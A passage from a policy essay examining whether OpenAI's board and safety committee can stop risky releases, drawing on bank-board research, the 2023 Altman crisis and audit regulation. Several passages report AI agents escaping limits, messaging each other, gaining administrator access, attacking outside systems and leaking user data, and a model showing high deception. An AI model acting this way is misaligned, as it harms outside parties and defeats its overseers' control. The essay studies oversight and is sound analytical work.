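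Directors who know they are poorly informed tend to rely on the share price, because outside analysts have worked hard to get it right and managers do not control it. AI safety has no equivalent measure. OpenAI Group's shares do not yet trade on a stock exchange, and even if they did, the price would reflect what investors expected to earn, not the harm a model might do to other people. So a director overseeing safety at an AI company may be even more dependent on managers than the directors Gilson and Gordon had in mind.

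The proposed remedy, Board 3.0, borrows from private equity firms, which buy companies and put their own people on the boards. These boards rarely have more than six members and sometimes meet weekly. They can call on analysts at the private equity firm, whose staff can spend thousands of hours a year monitoring one company. A public company would keep some ordinary directors for compliance work and add a few "empowered" ones in mid-career, who would sit on a strategy review committee. An office of analysts inside the company would support them, and they could also hire outside consultants. The company would pay these directors mainly in shares that they had to hold for the long term, and would limit how long they served so that managers had less chance to win them over.

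The analysts are the part of Board 3.0 most worth copying at an AI company. Safety directors should not be paid in shares, because that would give the best-informed people on the board a personal reason to want a release. Gilson and Gordon designed Board 3.0 mainly to help directors judge business strategy and stand up to activist hedge funds, although they also suggest it for complex fields like finance, where a company's failure can damage the whole economy. They concede that ordinary directors' fear of embarrassment, which they see as a handicap in business decisions, may make those directors better at compliance. That fear could also make them better at overseeing safety.

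There are other reasons for doubt. Private equity firms have also made money from debt and tax advantages, so their success does not show how much their boards contributed. Gilson and Gordon argue, however, that those advantages have shrunk. Private equity directors have the owner's backing when they confront a chief executive, which a director with a good staff but no large shareholder's support would lack. The analysts might also go easy on managers they hoped to work for later.

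Gilson and Gordon acknowledge that the office would cost money and that well-informed directors would cause friction by questioning the company's plans, so they want Board 3.0 to be optional. Leaving the choice to companies works reasonably well for business strategy, since a chief executive who volunteers for closer scrutiny shows confidence in the plan. But it is a serious weakness for safety, because the company that most needs a better-equipped board may be the least willing to have one.

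### Two studies of banks

Bank directors are comparable because they also oversee technical risks that could hurt people outside the company. *Boards of Banks* (Ferreira, Kirchmaier and colleagues, 2025) studied banks in 90 countries between 2000 and 2020 and found that their directors were highly independent but had little previous banking experience. After the 2008 financial crisis, many reformers thought this lack of expertise had contributed to it.

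By contrast, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis and performed worse during it.

*Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, a 2010 draft by Minton, Taillard and Williamson, covered banks and similar institutions with more than $1 billion in assets from 2003 to 2008. The sample included between 193 and 322 institutions in any one year. The draft defined a financial expert as someone who worked in finance, including a company's accountant or a professor of economics. On average, experts made up 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008, and more than a fifth of the banks had none.

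The average bank's shares lost 40% of their value in 2007 and 2008. A bank with one standard deviation more expertise on its board, a typical step up from the average, lost about a further 5%. Accounting for each bank's property lending and similar exposures removed this link in the full sample, but not among the larger banks. Larger banks with more experts on their boards had also entered the crisis with less capital to absorb losses.

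The researchers counted only experts who were independent directors, and found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked them to approve risky plans. In a 2011 summary, Minton and colleagues suggested two other explanations. Experts may have favoured risk because they owed their duty to shareholders, who do not bear the whole loss when a bet fails badly, or they may have been comfortable with complicated products because they knew them well. Banks that wanted to take risks may also have recruited more experts, in which case the experts may not have caused the risk-taking.

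Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, looked at a different kind of expertise, the people inside a bank whose job is to limit its risks. They studied 72 listed American bank groups that together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they scored the bank's risk function on six points:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
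- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether they were among the five best-paid executives
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

Banks with higher scores lost less on their worst days. The average bank's shares fell by 4.7% on the worst 5% of trading days, compared with roughly 4.1% to 4.4%, depending on the method, for a bank scoring one standard deviation higher. That is a modest difference in ordinary years, but banks with strong risk functions before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it. Ellul and Yerramilli ran several tests of whether cautious banks simply take less risk and also hire stronger risk officers. They concluded that this could not explain the whole pattern,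 but they admit that it is very hard to separate the effect of a bank's caution from that of its risk function.

Together, the two studies suggest that expertise reduces risk only when the expert has a reason to use it that way, though neither settles what makes a board safe. In the first study, independence from managers was not enough to reduce risk because the expert directors still served shareholders. An AI expert might similarly use their knowledge to approve a risky model with more confidence. SSC members owe their duty to the mission, not investors, so the committee may have less of this problem than a bank's board.

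Ellul and Yerramilli also found that banks with more experienced directors tended to have weaker risk functions, perhaps because those boards thought they could manage without strong ones. That is a reason for the SSC not to treat appointing a brilliant director as a substitute for hiring staff. The finding doesn't justify choosing ignorant directors, and the risk score itself gave credit for having an experienced one. *Banking on the Lawyers* (2023) argues that bank directors need the skill to think critically about risk as well as formal independence. Directors can have that skill without knowing how to make the product. For example, a director who has never trained a model could still ask what a test would have missed, which even an experienced developer might forget to do.

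Companies do not reliably fix the problem after a bad scare either. Over the following decade, banks that suffered large losses in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management than other banks and did not strengthen it any faster. OpenAI may respond better to the Hugging Face incident, but outsiders should not assume it will.

### Who sits on the Safety and Security Committee

According to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), the SSC had four members in November 2025. Kolter, its chair, has studied AI since the early 2000s. Another member, Paul Nakasone, is a retired general who used to command the US military's cyber operations. He and the other two members also sat on OpenAI's board.

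Kolter told O'Brien that the committee deals with biological weapons, cyberattacks, the theft of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and the effects of chatbots on people's mental health. No one is an expert in all of these. Kolter and Nakasone have obvious strengths in machine learning and cybersecurity, but they would probably need outside help with a question about viruses or suicidal teenagers.

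Christiano joined them in September 2026. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation said he would be an independent voice and challenge prevailing assumptions.

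His own explanation was much gloomier than a typical new director's. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He called these subjective estimates, not the output of a precise model. He gave two main reasons:

1. AI may soon be able to do all AI research by itself. Better AI researchers would then build still better ones, and six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade.
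2. Companies train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can. This could teach agents to seek power and cover their tracks, and Christiano thinks recent incidents show that the danger is more than theoretical.

He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it was willing to slow development when necessary and share evidence about its safeguards. He added that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

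The bank directors may have grown comfortable with a risk because they understood the product. Christiano seems unlikely to make that mistake, but he has only one vote on the committee. He also asked the public to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. His appointment is good news about the committee's expertise, but by that standard it is little evidence of whether the committee does its job.

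Christiano's government post creates a conflict of interest, since the agency he advises evaluates the models of OpenAI and its competitors. According to a footnote in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, "as a Senior Technical Advisor" he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. On the natural reading, this limits his work for the government, not for the committee. The precaution is sensible, but it means the government loses his help with evaluations. The SSC also has to share his time with another employer, as it shares Kolter's with a university.

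### Who works for the committee

In November 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode and one of OpenAI's sharper critics, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the SSC, particularly if it could hire staff. Ten months later he co-signed Not For Private Gain's review, which found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company.

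The Foundation had been hiring for other purposes. It had recruited OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba to lead its AI resilience grants and Jacob Trefethen to lead its life sciences grants, but it had no chief executive. Under the 2025 agreements, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. The contract with the details is not public, and the coalition rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this point.

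This finding is weaker than it may sound, because a company can assign people to a committee without announcing it, and the review came out before Christiano's appointment. But OpenAI could easily answer the criticism by stating how many people work for the SSC and who can dismiss them. The coalition asked OpenAI to do roughly this in its first annual report on the mission, with specific figures for funding, personnel and access to OpenAI's technology.

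Money should not be an obstacle to hiring staff. The Foundation announced in March 2026 that it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. A staff of 20, at a generous $1 million each, would cost 2% of that.

Even a much smaller staff would give the board far more hours for safety. Five directors who each spent 40% of an average director's hours on safety would together spend 300 to 640 hours a year on it, while five full-time analysts would work about 9,000. The analysts could read raw test results before a briefing, repeat a few of the tests, and track incidents that looked minor on their own. Internal auditors mostly check whether the company followed its rules, but these analysts would also judge whether its safety arguments were sound.

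Who employs the committee's staff affects both their knowledge and their independence. If OpenAI Group lends the committee engineers for a year, they will know the systems well but may worry about what their old managers will think when they return. Analysts whom the committee hires, pays and can dismiss would be freer to disagree, but they would need guaranteed access to the models and more time to learn how the systems work.

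The best argument against a separate staff is that good safety researchers are scarce, and a researcher who checks other people's work is not directly making a model safer. Directors could also become as dependent on their own analysts as they were on managers. Still, directors with two sources of advice would at least find out when those sources disagreed, and the July incident suggests that OpenAI's existing teams would benefit from a second opinion.

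### The dispute over the preparedness team

The committee also depends on the company's own risk specialists, and what happened to them came into dispute in August 2026. OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and divided its work among existing teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report on the technology site The Next Web and concluded that no single team now had the whole picture.

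An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI's ability to improve itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article on 18 August and admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

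In both accounts, senior specialists are responsible for separate kinds of risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts disagree about whether those specialists still form a team. That is hard to judge from outside, and the disagreement may partly be about wording.

Companies have good reason to place specialists in the teams that do the work, where they hear about problems sooner and know the details. But these specialists can miss a problem that spans more than one specialty. In the July incident, agents on cybersecurity tests found ways to communicate and escape their limits, which raised questions about both hacking and whether people can control AI agents. A cybersecurity specialist might have seen an impressive exploit, while someone who studied loss of control might have worried more about the messages.

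On OpenAI's account, Jain is the person who should put these pieces together. The bank research suggests asking how senior that job is, whether its holder can overrule the people building the models, and how often that person meets the board's committee. The committee also loses expertise when safety staff leave, since an experienced specialist could have told it whether a strange result was new. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face, and that many other safety staff have left.

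## Fourth check: whether the board can stop a release under commercial pressure

Directors who have the evidence, understand it and have good staff still need the company to obey them. OpenAI's 2023 board had the power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. Formal authority lets directors give an order, but the order must also stay in force until the directors themselves are satisfied, even while other people are losing money because of it.

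### What the safety committee may order

The 2025 agreements let the SSC require safeguards or halt a release, and also promised it a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has disclosed nothing about this right, including whether it still exists. The committee can clearly halt a release, but without seeing the contract, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee could also stop a training run.

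The Preparedness Framework predates the agreements, and by September 2026 OpenAI had not updated it to include the power to halt a release. Under the framework, the committee still only oversees leadership's decisions. That could make a release harder to stop, because the committee would have to step in and object, perhaps a week before a launch customers already expect, whereas if its approval were required, it could stop the release by doing nothing.

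### How the pressure reaches directors

Commercial pressure on a board starts with the cost of computing power. Altman testified in May 2026 that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). A company that spends more than it earns has to keep raising money from investors. They usually cannot withdraw what they have already invested, but they can refuse to invest more, so a board that upsets them risks losing the money for next year's computing power. This gave Microsoft leverage in 2023 even though it had no seat on the board. *OpenAI governance by force*, an analysis by the investment research firm Sacra, describes Microsoft as the most influential stakeholder in OpenAI.

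Early investors also had a lot to protect. Khosla Ventures had invested $50 million, and Sacra estimated that its stake was worth $4.3 billion on paper at the price investors were offering in November 2023.

Employees feel the pressure through their shares. Staff of a private company cannot sell shares on a stock exchange, so they depend on occasional sales that the company arranges. The news site GZERO Media reported that investors valued OpenAI at $29 billion in April 2023 and by November were preparing to buy employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Shares worth $1 million at the new valuation would have been worth about $340,000 at the old one, ignoring any shares issued in between. A board decision that scared off the buyers could therefore cost an ordinary engineer more than a year's salary.

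Normally, an unhappy employee who quits has to find another job and leave good colleagues behind. A rich partner can remove most of that risk by hiring the whole team. Microsoft was well placed to do so because it had plenty of money and also had rights to OpenAI's technology, so staff could have continued similar work.

Competition increases the commercial pressure to release, because a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. Its customers can leave, and investors and staff may follow them. If every company stopped together, a delay would mostly postpone revenue.

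Since the restructuring, commercial pressure also reaches the nonprofit Foundation through its stake in the company, which Not For Private Gain puts at close to $200 billion. If a long delay cut the company's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion, twenty times the minimum it planned to spend in its first year of large-scale grants. Even under the mission-only rule, a director might consider the diseases that $20 billion could help cure, and sincerely regard curing them as part of the mission.

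Commercial pressure can sway even a director who cares only about the mission. Such a director can reason that OpenAI will have no influence over how AI develops if it runs out of money or loses its best researchers. That argument has some truth in it, but it can be made for almost every release, so a board that always accepts it will almost never stop one.

### Why the 2023 dismissal failed

OpenAI's board faced all of these pressures except competition within one weekend. Microsoft's executives learned of Altman's dismissal a minute before the public did, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft first said it remained committed to the partnership, but on Saturday it joined other investors in pushing for Altman's return. By Monday morning, more than 500 employees had signed the letter threatening to leave, and the count later reached 745 out of 770.

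The share sale gave employees a financial reason to sign. The offer was due to close in early December, and the buyers had not yet sent the money. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. The sale went ahead after he returned.

Microsoft's job offer made the employees' threat to leave OpenAI believable. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave, and Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined him. Fortune (2023) credits the threat of departures with ending the crisis.

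Leaving would have been expensive for the staff too. If nearly everyone had moved to Microsoft, their OpenAI shares would have lost most of their value, and Microsoft would have had to make up the difference. Most of them presumably wanted Altman back at OpenAI more than they wanted to work at Microsoft, and threatening to leave was the best way to get him back. Nobody knows how many would have left if the directors had refused to reinstate him, and refusing would have put the entire company at risk.

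Such a threat also gets stronger as more people join it. An engineer who expects 5% of colleagues to leave has good reason to stay, because the company will survive and the shares will keep some value, but has good reason to leave too if the expected figure is 90%. Once several hundred people had signed, even someone who agreed with the board might have signed to avoid being left at an empty company.

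Better preparation could have changed the outcome. Microsoft's first reaction suggests that it might have accepted a new chief executive if the board had given it some warning and a convincing explanation. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey's account, describes a board that came to distrust Altman but could not persuade executives and employees that he should go. Even Sutskever, who had written the case against Altman, said by Monday that he deeply regretted his part in removing him, which made it hard to ask 770 people to trust the decision.

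But no explanation would have changed the value of the shares or stopped Microsoft from hiring. Preparing properly also risked alerting Altman, which was Toner's reason for secrecy. His supporters organised quickly after the dismissal, which makes that reason more plausible.

Both explanations seem partly right. The money probably explains why strong opposition formed so quickly, and the board's silence helps explain why it became almost unanimous. If the directors had had written evidence to show people, they might have kept a third of the staff, which might have been enough to keep the company running under someone else. They would probably still have lost the share sale for a time, and they would have needed the nerve to accept that.

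The episode is also an imperfect guide to how a dispute over a dangerous model would go. Tong, Dastin and Hu (2023), in *Exclusive-OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, reported for Reuters that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. But the board did not give this or any other safety concern as its reason for firing Altman, so it never asked employees to accept a delay for safety. Some who signed the letter calling for Altman's return might well have supported such a delay.

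### Why a small power can be more useful

A director choosing between a delay and a dismissal should consider how likely each is to hold, as well as how much good it would do. A simple formula captures the comparison:

expected value = (chance that the order holds × benefit if it holds) − cost of trying

The numbers below are invented, and the directors pay the cost whether or not the order holds.

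| Order | Benefit if it holds | Chance of holding | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | 30 | 90% | 1 | 26 |
| Dismiss the chief executive | 100 | 20% | 50 | −30 |

The board should choose the delay, even though a dismissal that held would do more than three times as much good. The directors would have to raise the chance of a dismissal holding above 50% to make it worth trying, and above 76% to make it better than the delay. Good preparation might achieve that and also reduce the damage, but OpenAI's board fell far short in 2023.

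The delay is more likely to succeed than a dismissal because everyone gives up less. Employees keep their jobs and their leader, investors wait a few weeks, and the chief executive can present the decision as ordinary caution. A board that fails to dismiss someone may never get another chance, but it can delay releases repeatedly, and managers who have accepted several short delays may come to treat the committee's approval as a normal part of launching a model.

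A board can delay only the models it knows about, so the power to delay a release would not have solved the 2023 directors' problem with what Altman told them. The board also needs a way to enforce a delay if the chief executive ignores it. Its own sanction is dismissal, but if everyone expects a dismissal to fail, the chief executive can treat the delay as optional. The 2025 agreements helped by giving California's attorney general a way to take OpenAI to court.

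The 90% chance of holding in the table is also optimistic for a delay that would badly hurt the company. Suppose the model is the company's most important product of the year, a stock market listing is a month away, and the committee wants to wait indefinitely. If the chance of holding fell to 30% and the cost rose to 10, the expected value would be −1, and a sensible director might not try. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. A listing would give the company more sources of capital and let employees sell shares without waiting for a special sale, both of which might help a board resist pressure. But investors would also reprice the shares within minutes of any announced delay.

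### What OpenAI has stopped since then

By December 2026 OpenAI had delayed, paused or shelved models several times, a much better record than an outsider might have predicted after the crisis. But a decision is evidence about the board only if it involved the board and the company had strong commercial reasons to resist it.

| Decision | Who decided, on the public record | The board's known part | Commercial reasons to resist |
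|---|---|---|---|
| Two formal delays, before mid-May 2026 | The SSC | It asked for both | Unknown |
| Pauses in research and training, summer 2026 | OpenAI, without naming anyone | None disclosed | Substantial, but for a few weeks |
| Training pause, late September 2026 | OpenAI, without naming anyone | None disclosed | Unclear |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI, with an explanation from its head of safety systems | None disclosed | Strong, though an earlier Astra was already on sale |

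#### Kolter's testimony

Kolter provided the only direct evidence that the SSC has held up a model. He testified in Musk v. Altman on 12 May 2026 that it had "sort of formally requested" a delay twice. He said it had also asked for more data before its final review on many other occasions, which delayed models too, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority. Even Not For Private Gain called this encouraging and rated OpenAI compliant with its commitment to let the SSC halt releases.

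Managers might not have pushed back because they accept the committee's authority, because the delays did little commercial harm, or because the committee only asked when it expected them to agree. The public does not know which models were involved, how long they were delayed or what was wrong with them. A formal request to delay a minor update by three days would count the same as one to delay the company's best model by three months.

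Kolter had some interest in making his committee look effective, but he was under oath and Musk's lawyers could question him, so his account is probably accurate. It shows that the committee doesn't approve everything immediately, but not that it could win an argument with managers who badly wanted to launch.

#### The summer pauses

OpenAI paused work in several stages in the summer of 2026. Right after the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped its research clusters from running frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet. On 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking skills in Astra. The next day it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 18 August it disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning.

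Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking skills. OpenAI said the pauses brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. A significant number of Astra tests and training jobs were still on hold pending better security, and OpenAI moved safety work to the new systems first.

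Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, ten days after saying that the run was on hold. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September Astra was on the market and so popular that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing power. That demand suggests that each week of delay cost OpenAI real money. But it may also mean that pausing a training run cost less than it seemed to, if OpenAI could use some of the idle chips to serve customers.

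A three-week pause may have been long enough. If the company had fixed the problem by then, waiting longer would have had no safety benefit. But Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for declaring Astra's hacking skills Critical without first updating the Preparedness Framework to specify which safeguards such a model needs, so the company was still working out its precautions when it already needed them.

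Neither of OpenAI's August statements mentions the board or the SSC. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. If so, managers were following the company's written rules. The SSC may have pressed for the pause or a longer one, or may have heard about it afterwards.

The pauses are also a weak test because OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop. During the July incident, its agents gained administrator access to the company's internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials. Even a company that cared only about profit would want to fix that. A harder test would be a danger that threatened only people outside the company.

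#### The September pause

OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press). Condon mentions no role for the board either.

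By then, lawmakers and technical experts wanted companies to slow down, while President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown, and Altman had told his staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. A board that wanted to stop training in September 2026 would have agreed with its chief executive. That is a good situation, but it is not evidence of what would happen if they disagreed.

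#### GPT-6.1 Astra

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra looks like the most commercially painful of these decisions. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people asked.

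The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where a new model would normally have been a highlight. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jasper Jackson, who describes these setbacks in the newsletter Transformer, gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" for the decision (Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). He expects cynics to call it a publicity stunt, but points to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems, so the announcement would be unlikely to please them.

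Other facts made the decision easier. GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier that month, so customers already had a recent model to use. OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so it kept most of what it had spent on training. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. OpenAI gave up about a month of sales of an improved product, which is a real sacrifice but a smaller one than "scrapped" suggests.

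Jackson describes the company's decision as seemingly unilateral, and the coverage names no director who took part in it. If managers shelved the model themselves, the SSC had nothing to overrule.

The committee could still have influenced the decision without doing anything visible. Managers who expect a refusal may withdraw a model before the committee meets. An effective board might therefore appear to do nothing, and outsiders could not tell it from a powerless one. The minutes of the SSC's meetings, or emails in which managers discussed whether the committee would approve the model, could show whether it influenced the decision.

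The strongest evidence that the board can stop a release would be a case in which managers wanted to launch, a delay threatened substantial revenue, and the committee maintained its refusal. One of Kolter's two delays may have been such a case, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell.

### Whether safety pays for itself

Safety is sometimes good for business, and when it is, a board rarely needs to resist commercial pressure. A company that uses an AI agent to handle invoices wants it to stick to that task and report honestly on what it did. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse at this than its predecessor, so shelving it may have protected sales as well as the public. Incidents also frighten customers. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted in September that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. A director who wants a delay can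 fairly tell investors that another such incident would cost them money.

Jain herself described a trade-off, however. In her account, a model that keeps stopping to check whether it has permission is safer but also lazier, and customers want one that gets on with the job. They probably care little about safety beyond its effect on their own business.

Reputation also works only if people find out who caused the harm. A company that cares only about money will accept a delay if:

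chance of harm × chance that people trace it to the company × loss if they do > cost of the delay

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a release has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, that the company would lose $10 billion if people traced the harm to it, and that a delay would cost $400 million. If people would trace the harm half of the time, the expected loss from launching is $500 million, so the company loses less by waiting. If they would trace it only one time in five, the expected loss is $200 million, so the company loses less by launching, even though the danger to the public is the same.

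OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that tracing harm to an AI model can be difficult. Jackson also criticises the company for apparently taking weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. A company that controls when its mistakes become public has some control over the commercial damage they cause.

Caution also brings commercial pressure sooner than it brings benefits. Users threatened to leave on the day OpenAI shelved a model, while any trust it gained will build slowly and may not last beyond the next incident. A careful company may also get little more credit than its rivals. Anthropic and Meta have admitted that their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and a customer who concludes that every AI company has this problem has no reason to pay more for the safest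 one.

Concern for reputation restrains a company least when the potential harm is greatest, because the company cannot lose more than it is worth, however much damage its model does. And if the SSC quietly blocked a dangerous model, OpenAI would bear the whole cost of the delay but earn no trust from customers unless it later published what had happened.

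## Fifth check: what outsiders can verify

The public has no reason to trust a safety committee whose work is private, even if that work is excellent. If the SSC examined every model closely for a year and found nothing worth stopping, outsiders could not tell that it hadn't just skimmed its briefings and approved everything.

Outsiders learn little about a committee from a year in which it publicly stops no model. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful committee would publicly stop a model in one year out of ten and a careless one never would. After a year with no public stop, someone who initially thought the two equally likely should lower their estimate of the chance that the committee is careful from 50% to 47% (0.9 ÷ 1.9).

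Suppose the committee publishes a record of the decisions it changed. If a careful committee could produce a convincing record nine years out of ten, and a careless one only two, the record raises the chance that the committee is careful from 50% to 82%. But if nobody can check the record, a careless committee might produce a convincing one eight years out of ten, and the chance rises only to 53%. The record is therefore more useful as evidence when a committee would struggle to produce it without careful oversight.

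### Four things to look for

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, list what a company should have to include when it describes who controls its AI:

1. A named person who made the decision and can answer for it afterwards. A committee or a job title is not enough.
2. The date on which the arrangement took effect, or will.
3. A number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions people challenged and how many changed as a result.
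4. A stop that someone has used, or has tested in front of independent observers. If neither has happened, the company should admit it.

They would treat an account that lacks any of these as no answer. They also warn against using the number of stops as a score, because a high number could mean either that the committee is vigilant or that the company keeps bringing it unsafe models. They think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative.

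A good entry for the SSC might read like this invented example: on 3 March the committee asked for two more weeks of biological testing on a named model, the tests exposed a gap in the safeguards, and the launch moved from 10 to 24 March. This entry would reveal no trade secrets, and former employees, customers and reporters could contradict it if it were false.

The test checks whether evidence exists, not whether anyone decided well, so a company could pass by naming an executive, counting forty challenges about trivial matters and rehearsing a stop on a model nobody wanted. A rehearsal also shows that the procedure works, but it is weak evidence that directors would use it the week before a stock market listing.

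Naming one person suits executives better than boards, since directors can act only as a group. For a board, the closest equivalent would be publishing each member's vote. Being named can also make people defensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing very sick patients. They want reviewers to judge how someone reached a decision rather than how it turned out. That should help, though few people will manage to separate the two after a disaster.

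The evidence behind the test is thin as well. It consists mostly of fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to quarantine, which the authors picked themselves and describe as principles rather than proof. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The independent body they want to judge companies' answers does not exist yet. The test is still useful as a minimum standard, because a company that cannot supply a date and a number has given outsiders nothing to check.

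### What company accounts have that AI safety lacks

Investors once had a similar problem with company accounts, because they could not tell an audit committee that had examined the books from one that had trusted the finance director. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books, was also earning millions from Enron. After Enron collapsed in 2001 and the telecoms company WorldCom followed in 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act required independent audit committees, and Duchin and colleagues used that requirement to study outside directors, but Congress did not rely on the committees alone.

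| Part of the system | How it works for accounts | Nearest equivalent for safety at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent committee | The audit committee hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor | The SSC, though OpenAI signs the agreements with outside assessors |
| Outside auditor | Gives an opinion on the accounts every year, against common standards | Assessors who study selected topics for a limited time |
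| Inspector of auditors | A public board inspects audit firms and can punish them | None |
| Personal certification | The chief executive and finance chief sign the accounts, and a wilfully false signature can mean up to 20 years in prison | No known equivalent |

Each part covers a weakness in another. An audit committee cannot recheck the books itself, so it hires an auditor. The company pays that auditor, who might be lenient with a good client, so an inspector checks the auditor's work. All of them depend on managers for documents, so managers face prison if they knowingly sign false accounts.

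*SOX after Ten Years* (2014), a review of a decade of research by John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan, concluded that financial reporting appears to have improved but that the evidence that the Act caused this is weak. The effect is hard to isolate because almost every large listed company in America came under the Act at about the same time, just after scandals that would have made managers and auditors more careful anyway. The review also found that the Act's costs were substantial and weighed most heavily on smaller companies.

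The evidence on the inspector is better. Some foreign governments refused to let the American board inspect audit firms in their countries, even when those firms' clients sold shares in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compares auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits.

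Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett came even closer to measuring credibility in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020). Inspections began at different times for different auditors and companies, so they could see what changed when each came under the new system. After inspections began, share prices moved more when a company announced its profits, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

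Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008) that after the Act, companies relied less on accounting choices to make their profits look better and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a target. Similarly, if outside assessors looked only at an AI company's released models, the company might take more of its risks with models that only its staff use.

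The best evidence therefore supports public inspection, which has no counterpart in AI safety. AI safety also lacks common standards. Accountants have agreed rules for what counts as revenue, but no one can yet state which test results would prove a frontier model safe, so a signed statement that a model is safe is worth rather little. But an executive could sign a narrower statement today, for instance that the SSC received every result that crossed a risk threshold, and an auditor could check it.

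### What is public about the SSC

The public knows who sits on the SSC and, in outline, what it can do, but much less about what it has decided. The best evidence is still Kolter's testimony about two formal delays, which shows that the power to stop has been used but gives no dates or names. That testimony became public only because Elon Musk sued, though OpenAI could have published the same information at any time.

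In September Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to cover eight topics in its first annual report on the mission. Four are about the SSC: what falls within its remit, how it has used its powers, what resources it has, and how it learned of safety incidents. The other four are:

- how directors manage their duties to two boards, including whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers
- how the company decides which directors are independent
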